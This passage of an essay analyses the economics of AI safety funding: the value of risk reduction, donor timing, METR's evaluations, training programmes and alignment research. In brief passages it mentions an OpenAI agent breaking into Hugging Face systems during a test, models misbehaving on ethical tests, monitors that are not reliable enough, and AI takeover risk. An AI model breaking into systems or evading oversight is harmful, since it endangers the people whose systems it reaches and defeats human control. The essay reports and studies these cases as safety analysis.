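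It is also unclear how the field could use so much money. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over a decade, or $1 billion a year. By comparison, 1% of US GDP is about $310 billion a year. A field with a few thousand researchers can't grow that fast. Much of the money would raise salaries or pay for weak projects, and some might make AI more capable. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion, about 0.3% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". Even that amount would have to go mostly to things money can buy quickly, such as computing power for safety experiments or secure data centres.

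In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questions whether safety spending is separate from AI development, noting that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. He says this won't happen because AI is too valuable.

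If Gans is right about the method, the main drawback of safety is that people would have to wait for the benefits of AI. Jones also studied this trade-off, asking what one-off risk of extinction people should accept if AI otherwise raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer is about 33% if people benefit a lot from extra consumption even when they are rich, and 2% or less if they don't. But if AI also halved death rates, even the more cautious group would accept about 25%, because they would be exchanging one risk of death for another. These results concern whether to have the technology at all, and people would lose much less from a delay of a few years than from giving it up.

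### What governments pay in practice

Judith Chevalier, another economist, agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but doubts that $10 million a life predicts what governments will pay to prevent extinction. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion to cut the chance of an asteroid collision that would kill its population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That saves roughly 4,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of at most about $0.75 million each, less than a tenth of the value Jones uses.

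Actual spending is weak evidence of what people should pay, or even of what they want. In a survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. Even at $0.75 million a life, lowering the risk by a basis point is worth about $25 billion to Americans, more than any of the published prices.

Her point about free-riding is harder to answer. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone, so each government would prefer that another one paid. A country that slows its own AI developers may also give rivals a reason to speed up, which could cancel some of the benefit.

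### Cheaper ways to save a life

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarizes Jones's paper. One commenter objected that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, 2,000 times less than the $10 million Jones would pay. Impatient_Longtermist replied that, to persuade policymakers, Jones was following standard government practice, which counts the lives of a country's own citizens.

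This is a reasonable defence of a calculation for the US government, but it doesn't help a donor who values all lives equally. Lowering the risk by one basis point saves 800,000 expected lives out of 8 billion. Saving as many people through global health would cost $4 billion, so AI safety is the better choice if it costs less than that per basis point. Jurkovic's and Rethink Priorities' estimates are well below $4 billion, and some of Duffy's are above it. At the $1.2 trillion per basis point in Jones's baseline, global health saves about 300 times as many lives per dollar.

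So the comparison also depends on effectiveness, which researchers can measure for malaria nets but not for AI safety. On the other hand, nets wouldn't keep saving lives for $5,000 each at the scale Jones discusses. At that price, $310 billion a year would save 62 million people annually, roughly the number who die each year from all causes.

### Later risks

Many people who want to prevent extinction care mostly about the generations that would otherwise never live, so a small reduction in risk can look enormously valuable. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the reduction is worth much less if humanity will keep facing other dangers.

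Suppose each century of human life is worth *v*, and extinction has the same probability *r* in every century. The expected value of the future, including this century, for people who survive this century's danger is then *v*/*r*. A project that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by *fr*, so the project is worth

$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv.$$

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because the level of risk cancels out of the calculation. Cutting the risk by a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, is worth less when the risk is higher, because survivors can expect a shorter future.

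The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calculates the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk when each dangerous century carries a 20% risk:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad finds little reason to expect a short period of danger followed by lasting safety. He considers three ways it might happen (growing wisdom, richer societies spending more on safety, and settlements on other planets) and thinks none would lower the risk enough. But he leaves aside a possibility that matters a lot to funders of AI safety, which is that advanced AI itself could end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single actor able to manage every other risk.

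Uncertainty also weakens Thorstad's conclusion. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to surviving a billion years. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.1% after two centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries in the first case and 16 in the second. The expected value is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 16, or about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times the value under constant risk. Thorstad could fairly ask what supports the 10% estimate.

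In the discussion of Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Philip Trammell said that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill had refuted another of Thorstad's papers, *The Scope of Longtermism*, before Thorstad wrote it. They had argued that tracking asteroids does more than twice as much good in the long run as the best global health charity does in the short run, even if the future has a fairly low value. Critics answered that scientists can predict asteroids precisely, while people disagree about whether some AI safety work helps or harms. Trammell said he was defending only his claim about Thorstad's paper, not AI safety work or longtermism.

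None of this affects the calculations by Jones or by Shulman and Thornley that count only people alive today. Thorstad accepts that some work may be effective enough to be justified by its benefits to those people alone.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) gives 10<sup>52</sup> as an example of how many people the future could contain. With a number that large, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would save more expected lives than rescuing everyone now alive. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let tiny chances of enormous gains decide everything, and many people reject any argument that leads to it. Shulman and Thornley add that a government guided by such numbers would have to cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would soon remove it.

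A milder version of the worry remains even if only living people count. At $69 million per basis point, a $1 million donation has about a 1-in-690,000 chance of saving 8 billion people, or 11,600 expected lives. The same money would almost certainly save about 200 people through global health charities. Road safety also involves tiny probabilities for each driver, but road deaths happen every day, so the lives saved become visible. Extinction can happen only once, and the donor will almost certainly make no difference to whether it does.

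A donor may reasonably prefer to save the 200 lives. But if 690 donors each ignore a chance this small, together they give up about a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing extinction, which most governments would think large enough to consider.

The 1-in-690,000 figure is also a guess, and some people are more averse to unknown odds than to known ones. Lashkari suggests modelling such people as assuming the worst of the plausible probabilities. They would then spend more on safety if they are unsure how dangerous AI is, but might spend nothing if they are unsure whether spending lowers the risk.

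## What can be observed of the effects of safety funding

Researchers can't estimate the effect of AI safety funding the way they estimated the effect of malaria nets, by giving nets to some villages and not to others and comparing the deaths. The forecaster Nuño Sempere explains in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that a trial of safety funding would need many copies of the world, some with the funding and some without.

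Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens wouldn't help much either. Suppose a donor thinks a programme is equally likely to leave the risk of catastrophe at 10% or cut it to 9%. The world's chance of surviving is then 90% or 91%, so if it survives, the donor should raise the probability that the programme worked only from 50% to 50.3%.

### What evaluators can measure instead

Evaluators can observe outcomes that come well before any catastrophe, such as whether a law passes or whether a test catches a dangerous model, but there are seldom enough of them for statistics. A group that lobbies for AI laws may work on only a few bills in its history, and elections and the news affect all of them.

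Fellowships provide larger samples and sometimes a natural experiment. Applicants who were narrowly accepted should be about as able as those who were narrowly rejected, so a later difference between their careers probably comes from the fellowship. Sempere suggests this comparison but thinks evaluators will seldom manage it. If a fellowship raises the share of people who later work in AI safety from 40% to 60%, an evaluator needs about 95 people on each side of the cut-off for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A programme with 20 borderline applicants on each side per year would take almost five years to supply them. If the rise is only from 50% to 60%, supplying enough applicants would take about nineteen years.

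Funders mostly rely on the judgement of grantmakers, who often have little time. According to Sempere, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, spends around an hour on each.

Sempere also tried to estimate the effect of the whole field. He guessed that AI safety work had lowered the probability of catastrophe by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. He also guessed that 300 to 10,000 people had done this work for three to seven years each, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year. This gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction. SoGive, the charity that commissioned the essay, suspected that all four ranges were inaccurate. The first range matters most, and it is a guess at the effect funders want to know.

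The essay also puts the cost of Rethink Priorities' megaproject at $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. This is about eighty times too low, since $8 billion for 60 basis points is over $130 million each. Someone who made this mistake about malaria nets would discover it when they tried to buy some, but there is little to correct estimates like this one.

### Where the money goes

Funders publish what they spend. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its 2025 giving to all causes at over $1 billion,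 so AI safety received about a third.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is much richer but has only begun to give on this scale. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which values its stake in OpenAI at $167 billion at the end of 2025. In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year, divided between medical research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience" (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*).

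| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Technical safety, security, fieldbuilding |
| OpenAI Foundation, all grants | $41 million | $1 billion approved in the eight months to early December | Medicine, jobs, communities, AI resilience |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | No separate figure | Over $130 million in the programme's first months | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |

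*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the approved total and adds that the foundation has paid out several hundred million dollars of it. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives the resilience figure. If the foundation divided that $130 million equally among the four areas, model safety would get about $33 million. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced a single programme of more than $125 million for medical datasets. Counting the foundation's whole $1 billion as safety spending would therefore greatly overstate the amount. The foundation also has a conflict of interest, because nearly all its wealth is a stake in OpenAI and a grant that slowed the AI industry could shrink its endowment.

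Coefficient Giving's figures are commitments, some of which will be spent over several years. Its 2026 grants include more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. So although commitments have nearly tripled, the amount of safety work done in 2026 has probably grown less.

Totals also depend on what counts as safety. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, lists Coefficient Giving's 2024 AI safety spending as about $50 million, less than a third of the funder's own figure. In September 2026, OpenAI pledged $1 billion for cyberdefence after one of its agents broke into systems at the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the pledge consists of AI tools, training and technical help for essential services. The tools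 are OpenAI's own products. This help may well prevent harm, but it does little to keep a superhuman AI under control.

Governments also pay for safety work. The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models, supports outside research and oversees an alignment research fund. OpenAI contributed to that fund in February, as Business Today (2026) reported, so anyone who adds up company and government announcements can easily count the same money twice.

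The largest gap in the totals is safety work inside AI companies, which don't publish what they spend on it. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power, which might have filled part of the gap, but Anthropic dropped the plan. The missing amount could be larger than everything in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, so if they spent 1% of that on safety, they would match Coefficient Giving.

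That revenue also gives a rough idea of how much developers spend on building AI. Companies use part of it to serve customers, but they also spend investors' money, and many other companies are building AI. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is therefore probably around 1% or less of what developers spend on making AI more capable.

### An evaluator that takes no company money

METR is a useful case because it depends on donations. It says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. It also reports that a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Its first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) described the plan to develop tests of whether AI can act as an autonomous agent,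 and to help companies and governments run them.

METR did produce such tests. METR's *Why donate?* describes its research on time horizons as "now central to forecasts" of AI's effects. This is a fundraising claim, but the forecasters' own work confirms it, since the AI Futures Project built its December 2025 model around METR's time horizons.

The effect of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is even easier to see. Within five days, Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027, and Mowshowitz wrote that many others had shortened their timelines too. An Associated Press story, which ran as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), brought the assessment to the general public the day it came out.

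The assessment was cheap. Two and a half people worked on it for eleven weeks, which is about half a year of one person's work, or roughly $265,000 at the $500,000 per researcher per year used earlier for Jurkovic's estimates. This excludes the years METR spent developing its methods and reputation, without which Anthropic might not have let METR's staff in and forecasters might not have believed them.

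Without METR, people would have had only Anthropic's own statements and its public models. Settling the question also required examining the unreleased models and private data. Anthropic could have paid a consultancy to do that, but readers would have had more reason to doubt the answer. So money from outside the industry probably made a difference here, but that doesn't mean each donor did. METR lists more than a dozen supporters, and if one of the smaller ones had given nothing, the others could probably have covered the gap.

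Donors also can't take all the credit, because the work needed Anthropic's cooperation. If the assessment required both the donors' money and Anthropic's consent, each side can truthfully say it wouldn't have happened without them, but giving both full credit would count it twice. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. When two contributors are both necessary, whichever joins second adds all the value, so each gets half the credit. Sempere mentions the rule as an unattainable ideal, because applying it properly requires knowing what every combination of contributors would have achieved.

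The terms of cooperation also limited the results, because Anthropic could redact what METR wrote. More donations can pay for more evaluators but don't give them the right to publish what they see.

It is much harder to say whether the assessment lowered the risk of catastrophe. METR may be changing how companies behave. In a May 2026 review, it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. Three months later, Anthropic let METR's staff work inside the company and shared a private version of its next risk report. The criticism may have led to the access, or Anthropic may have planned it anyway. METR also designed an early version of the policies under which developers tie their safeguards to their models' measured abilities. Many companies have since adopted such policies, though the disagreement over Anthropic's early-warning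 threshold shows how hard they can be to apply.

More accurate forecasts could do harm. A government that learns that AI is doubling the speed of AI research may start to regulate it, while a rival company or an investor may spend more on using AI in the same way. People can observe that forecasts moved, but not yet which of these reactions is stronger.

### Training programmes

Training programmes for researchers publish figures on what their participants do afterwards. Longterm Wiki reports that 78% of former participants in MATS, one of the best-known programmes, now work on alignment, and that over 40% of people in Anthropic's fellowship were hired full-time. These figures are second-hand, and even if they are exactly right, they don't show what the programmes achieved.

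MATS picks the most promising applicants from people who already want to work on alignment. Suppose a programme costs $60,000 per participant and 78% of participants go on to work in the field. If 50% would have done so anyway, the programme adds 28 people for every hundred participants, at about $214,000 each. If 70% would have done so anyway, it adds 8, at $750,000 each. Only a comparison with similar people who didn't take part can show which estimate is closer, and published success rates don't include one.

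A participant who takes a job in the field may also be displacing another candidate. An organisation with one vacancy will hire one person with or without the training programme, so the programme's benefit is only how much better the person hired is than the next-best candidate. On the other hand, a good enough researcher may start a new organisation and create jobs for others, and a count of former participants doesn't include those jobs.

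The fellowship's hiring rate is even more ambiguous. If Anthropic hired most of these people, a donor who pays for similar training elsewhere may partly be subsidising an AI company's recruitment, as one of the safety leaders surveyed in February complained. Whether this lowers risk depends on what the new employees work on and whom the company would have hired instead.

### Alignment training

Some of the most encouraging technical results come from an AI company. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though the training was about other people's choices. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

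The researchers also tried a more obvious method, training a model directly on cases like those in the test. Its score on that test improved but its results in separate audits did not, so there was no sign that the model had become safer in general. Intermediate outputs such as test scores are usually the best evidence available, but a funder who paid for better scores alone would have paid for this method too, and got very little for the money.

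A model can pass every test and still misbehave in use. If it misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent test cases, its true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 0.3% (the usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of cases). At a million uses a day, that could mean 3,000 failures daily, and there could be more if real use differs from the test cases.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training can carry over to very different situations, while Lindsey described what often happens in practice. Lindsey's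 account is probably the better guide to how well the next alignment project will do, though it is a team's overall judgement rather than an experimental result.

Lindsey's own field has also had mixed results. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but Anthropic now uses tools that translate models' internal activity into text to help monitor them. The team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

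None of this is strong evidence about the value of a donation. Anthropic sells Claude, and customers don't want a model that misbehaves, so the company had a commercial reason to do the work without donors' help. Philanthropy may have contributed indirectly, by funding earlier public research or the training of some of the researchers. But it is more likely to make a difference where companies have little reason to act, such as checking their claims about their own models or preparing for failures that would appear only in systems much more capable than today's.

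### Did safety research speed up AI?

Learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety research that may have backfired. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people compare two short clips of an AI's behaviour. A second model learns to predict which clip people prefer, and the AI is trained to behave in ways that model predicts people will prefer. The researchers wanted a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down, which is part of the alignment problem.

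The method also proved very useful commercially. OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times as large. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, released later that year, and critics argue that ChatGPT set off the rush of investment that followed.

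Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the effect on the pace of AI was small. He argued that companies could have got nearly the same benefit by training models to imitate good answers written by people, and that they would have developed feedback methods themselves as these became more valuable. He also argued that if the method had been held back, people would have underestimated their AI systems for longer, and progress would have been more sudden once they found out. He is defending his own work, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But the 2022 results give some support to his point about imitation, because the small model had learned from written examples as well as feedback.

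The dispute is about how much sooner advanced AI will arrive because of this research. On the earlier assumption that an extra year of preparation would lower the risk by one percentage point, bringing advanced AI forward by a month raises the risk by about 8 basis points. The research would have to have lowered the risk by at least that much in other ways to avoid raising it overall. Christiano's critics and defenders could agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about the number of months, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed if ChatGPT had not been released in 2022.

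Safety funders have also supported AI companies directly. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky got a seat on its board as part of the deal. Sempere raises the possibility that the AI safety community has done net harm, because people close to it helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the success of those companies attracted imitators. His cost estimate of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point does not account for this possibility. He also suggests that any harm from drawing attention to AI may be in the past, since everyone now knows that AI is powerful. If he is right, the field's history is a poor guide to the good or harm a donation does today.

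### People or money

If the safety leaders surveyed in February are right that the field lacks talent more than money, the next donation may achieve little. Coefficient Giving partly agrees, writing that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them" and that staff time is the main limit on its own impact. But it also expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets.

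Together these statements point to a third shortage, of people able to judge proposals. Coefficient Giving has tried to reduce it by simplifying its approvals. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, for example, is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, and Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for him twelve days after their first conversation. As long as staff time is the limit, giving Coefficient Giving another million dollars would do little. The money could do much more if it went directly to a good project that Coefficient Giving had turned down or never had time to consider, but the donor would need the same scarce skill to recognise such a project.

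There is less evidence from applicants. METR is among the field's most successful organisations, and its founder, Beth Barnes, has still publicly asked for donations. Her appeal alone is weak evidence that the field is short of money, because all charities ask for donations. METR could also be short of money it will accept even if the field is well funded, because it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, who include many of the people with both an interest in AI safety and the money to support it. One person who replied to Barnes's appeal pointed out that many grantmakers can give only or mainly to ordinary charities, so organisations with the legal status that allows more lobbying may find it harder to raise money.

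Higher pay attracts people, so extra money can partly relieve a shortage of talent. If a 10% rise in pay brings in 10% more researchers, a field that triples its payroll gets 73% more researchers, each paid 73% more. If the same rise brings in 33% more, tripling the payroll gives about 2.3 times as many researchers. A shortage of talent therefore makes extra money less effective, but not useless. Spending on computing power avoids this problem, and Coefficient Giving is encouraging the organisations it supports to budget for more computing power and higher salaries.

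Its grant to Epoch AI is a small test of whether talent is the only limit. The grant is $68 million over three years, more than twice what it gave Epoch AI in the previous four, so its support per year has risen at least 2.7-fold. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. If talent were the only limit, costs should be rising much faster than capacity, and so far they don't seem to be. This is one organisation, which has other sources of income and hasn't finished carrying out its plan, and capacity is not the same as useful research. But funders could repeat the comparison for every large grant they made in 2026.

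They would also need to ask where the new people came from. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving was already working on alignment and had been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. The grant's effect is therefore the difference between what he and his colleagues achieve at Resolution and what they would have achieved in their previous jobs. If Tsimerman's institute persuades a mathematician to leave number theory, the field gains an additional person, though one who still has to learn the subject.

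## How the arrival date changes the value of money now

A donor with a dollar for AI safety can spend it today or invest it and spend more later. At 7% a year, the dollar becomes $1.40 in five years. But it buys no safety if the critical period has passed by then, for instance because AI has already taken over. If *p* is the chance of that, the saved dollar is worth

$$(1-p)\times1.07^5.$$

If there is a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives before the saved money is spent, a saved dollar is worth $0.70 on average, so spending now is better. If the chance is 10%, a saved dollar is worth $1.26, so saving is better. The two choices are equal when the chance is about 29%.

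The AI Futures Project's forecasters see a roughly even chance that AI that beats top experts at nearly everything will arrive before 2028. For someone who agrees and treats arrival as the deadline, a dollar saved for five years is worth at most $0.70. For someone who puts the chance of arrival within five years at 80%, it is worth $0.28. The LEAP forecast behind the 2050 date implies a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. If that chance is spread evenly across the years, it comes to about 8% over five years, and the saved dollar is worth $1.29.

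The date after which money no longer helps may differ from the date AI arrives. A donor who thinks money will still help for two years after arrival should use the chance that AI arrives within three years as the chance that money stops helping within five.

### Time to mature and time to learn

Many projects take years to produce results, so even money spent today can have its effect too late. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a book, which needs about five years to have much influence. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and he sees about a 20% chance that it arrives within five years, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For someone who puts that chance at 80%, the book keeps 20%. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains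 the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

Waiting also has a benefit, because people will understand the problem better later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord used the term "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of seeing a distant danger clearly. Someone who works on one early may choose the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or do work that others would have done anyway. Ord thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Work that helps a field grow or choose its direction could be worth ten times as much if done early, because its benefits last longer. Research that must be done in a fixed order also needs an early start, though Ord was least sure how much this matters.

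Ord relied on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. LEAP's date of 2050 is 24 years away today, so a donor who accepts it is in nearly the position Ord described, and should still favour training people and building organisations over narrow technical projects. A donor who expects AI in 2027 should favour the narrow technical projects now.

### A model of the best spending rate

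Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, combined several of these effects in one model. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk, which they put at $4 billion, and who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder buys research and influence over AI developers. Leaving out influence and some other details, the model is

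$$\frac{dM}{dt}=rM-x,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=x^{0.3},\qquad U=\int_0^\infty \frac{p(t)}{1+e^{-l(R-R_0)}}\,dt.$$

Money *M* grows at rate *r* and falls with spending *x*, which adds to the stock of research *R*. The fraction in the integral is the chance *p*(*t*) that AGI arrives at time *t* times the chance that it then goes well, which follows an S-shaped curve. *R*<sub>0</sub> is the amount of research that gives even odds of success, and *l* sets how steep the curve is.

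The exponent of 0.3 is a strong reason to start early, because doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research that year. Spending $100 million a year for ten years therefore buys five times as much research as spending $1 billion in a single year. But Cook and Corlouer assume that the funder's money initially grows by 20% a year, slowing towards 8.5%, which favours saving.

These are roughly the shares of its money that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030:

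| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

The community was spending at most 3% a year at the time. In the medium case with a 2030 median, the best schedule scores 39% higher than spending a constant 4%. In the hard case with a 2050 median, it scores less than 2% higher, so the timing of spending hardly matters. Hard problems require the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far away, probably because a patient funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

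When Cook treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain, the best simple plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. In an earlier toy model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline.

The model also links timing to the price of risk reduction. Adding 10%, or $400 million, to the starting money raises the score from 0.317 to 0.332. If the score is read as a probability of success, the gain is 1.5 percentage points, which costs about $2.7 million per basis point. But Cook and Corlouer tell users to consider only worlds where effort can change the outcome. If there is a 25% chance that we live in such a world, the price rises to about $11 million per basis point.

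All these results depend on guesses. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". It assumes the funder can't change when AI arrives, so it can't estimate the value of work to slow AI down. It also doesn't properly account for research that other people fund, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness.

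Saved money can also disappear before anyone spends it. Of the $32.3 billion counted in the effective altruism movement, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks later, in November 2022.

### More donors later

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion, according to *From Carnegie to Claude* (AFP, in Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. It is unclear how much of this money will go to AI safety,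 or how soon.

Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, thinks this is a reason to give now. Its *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* gives the example of a donor whose $1 billion would be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, other donors' AI shares will have grown tenfold too, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of a pool of $1 trillion a year.

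If each doubling of a year's spending does the same amount of good, the $1 billion given now is worth one doubling, and the $10 billion given later is worth about a seventieth of one. Manifund's figure of $1 trillion a year looks far too high, since it starts from $100 billion a year and Anthropic's whole fund might be worth $100 billion in total. But even if the fund grew tenfold and paid out 5% a year, it would give $50 billion a year, and the donor's $1 billion now would still do nearly four times as much good as the $10 billion later.

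However, this calculation assumes that projects nobody funds this year are lost. If they are still available later, only the total spent before the critical period matters. The patient donor then adds $10 billion to that total instead of $1 billion, so saving is better unless the money comes too late.

A technical experiment can often wait a year, but work on an election can't. Organisations are somewhere in between, because they need time to hire people and earn trust, however much money they get later. Coefficient Giving cites this as a reason to expand now, and says that resources an organisation receives today are worth more than resources that arrive in two years.

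### Waiting for cheap AI labour

The strongest case for saving is that AI itself may soon do safety research. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, when AI workers could remove the hiring problems that make organisations hard to expand. They think investments could plausibly grow 10-fold to 100-fold by then. If investments grow 10-fold, saving beats spending now unless the chance of being too late is above 90%.

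That figure is based on the return being independent of the arrival date, but AI shares will probably rise most if powerful AI arrives soon. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI arrives within five years and the donor's shares grow tenfold, and a 50% chance that it doesn't and they grow 1.4-fold. Each dollar saved then grows to $5.70 on average. If money is useless once AI has arrived, only the second case counts, and the saved dollar is worth $0.70. If money works as well during an intelligence explosion as before, the saved dollar is worth the full $5.70. MacAskill and Davidson's case therefore depends on how much a donor can still achieve during an intelligence explosion.

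Mowshowitz thinks money saved for later will help very little, because by then people will either have already lost or be winning and have plenty of money, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on *Contra MacAskill*. Another commenter traces the disagreement to different goals. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so he cares more about improving those futures than about preventing extinction. Saving makes more sense for that goal.

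For research on preventing a takeover, the question is how much work AI can do before it becomes dangerous. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate from Greenblatt that he called quite optimistic. AI might make safety work three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another. If delays and other difficulties waste half the benefit, safety researchers gain about six extra years' worth of work.

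Six years of extra work would be a lot, but developers would also use AI to speed up their own research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before most areas of safety research do. One reason to expect this is that companies can quickly test whether a model has become more capable, but it is much harder to check whether it would stay safe once it could overpower people.

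AI labour also needs chips. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that once an AI can do a job, a donor could employ any number of equally skilled copies without having to search for them. But the donor would have to buy computing power just when AI companies wanted it most. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* notes that some safety methods also require large training runs inside those companies, so they need the company's agreement as well as money.

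The same post argues that people should start now. It distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a process that people have designed, from research automation, in which AI also comes up with the ideas. Many safety pipelines are ready for pipeline automation, and AI should be able to do much of the technical work on evaluations and monitoring before it can help much to identify threats. METR's experience with AI-designed evaluations suggests that research automation is harder. Paying for tools and computing power now also gives researchers practice before more capable systems arrive. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on its view that better AI was making technical safety work more valuable.

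MacAskill accepts that some early spending is worthwhile, especially if it helps donors spend more effectively later. According to Manifund, a draft of his argument suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of its current budget by the end of 2029, while Manifund recommends 30% to 50%. Counting from August 2026, that is about 1.5% a year compared with 10% to 18%. The draft's rate is below every result in Cook and Corlouer's table, though they didn't assume that AI labour would make money so useful at the end. Manifund has an interest in early giving, and suggests its own regranting programme as a place for $100 million.

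Even MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A donor with $10,000 can give it all to the best project available today, while one with $10 billion would soon run out of good projects.
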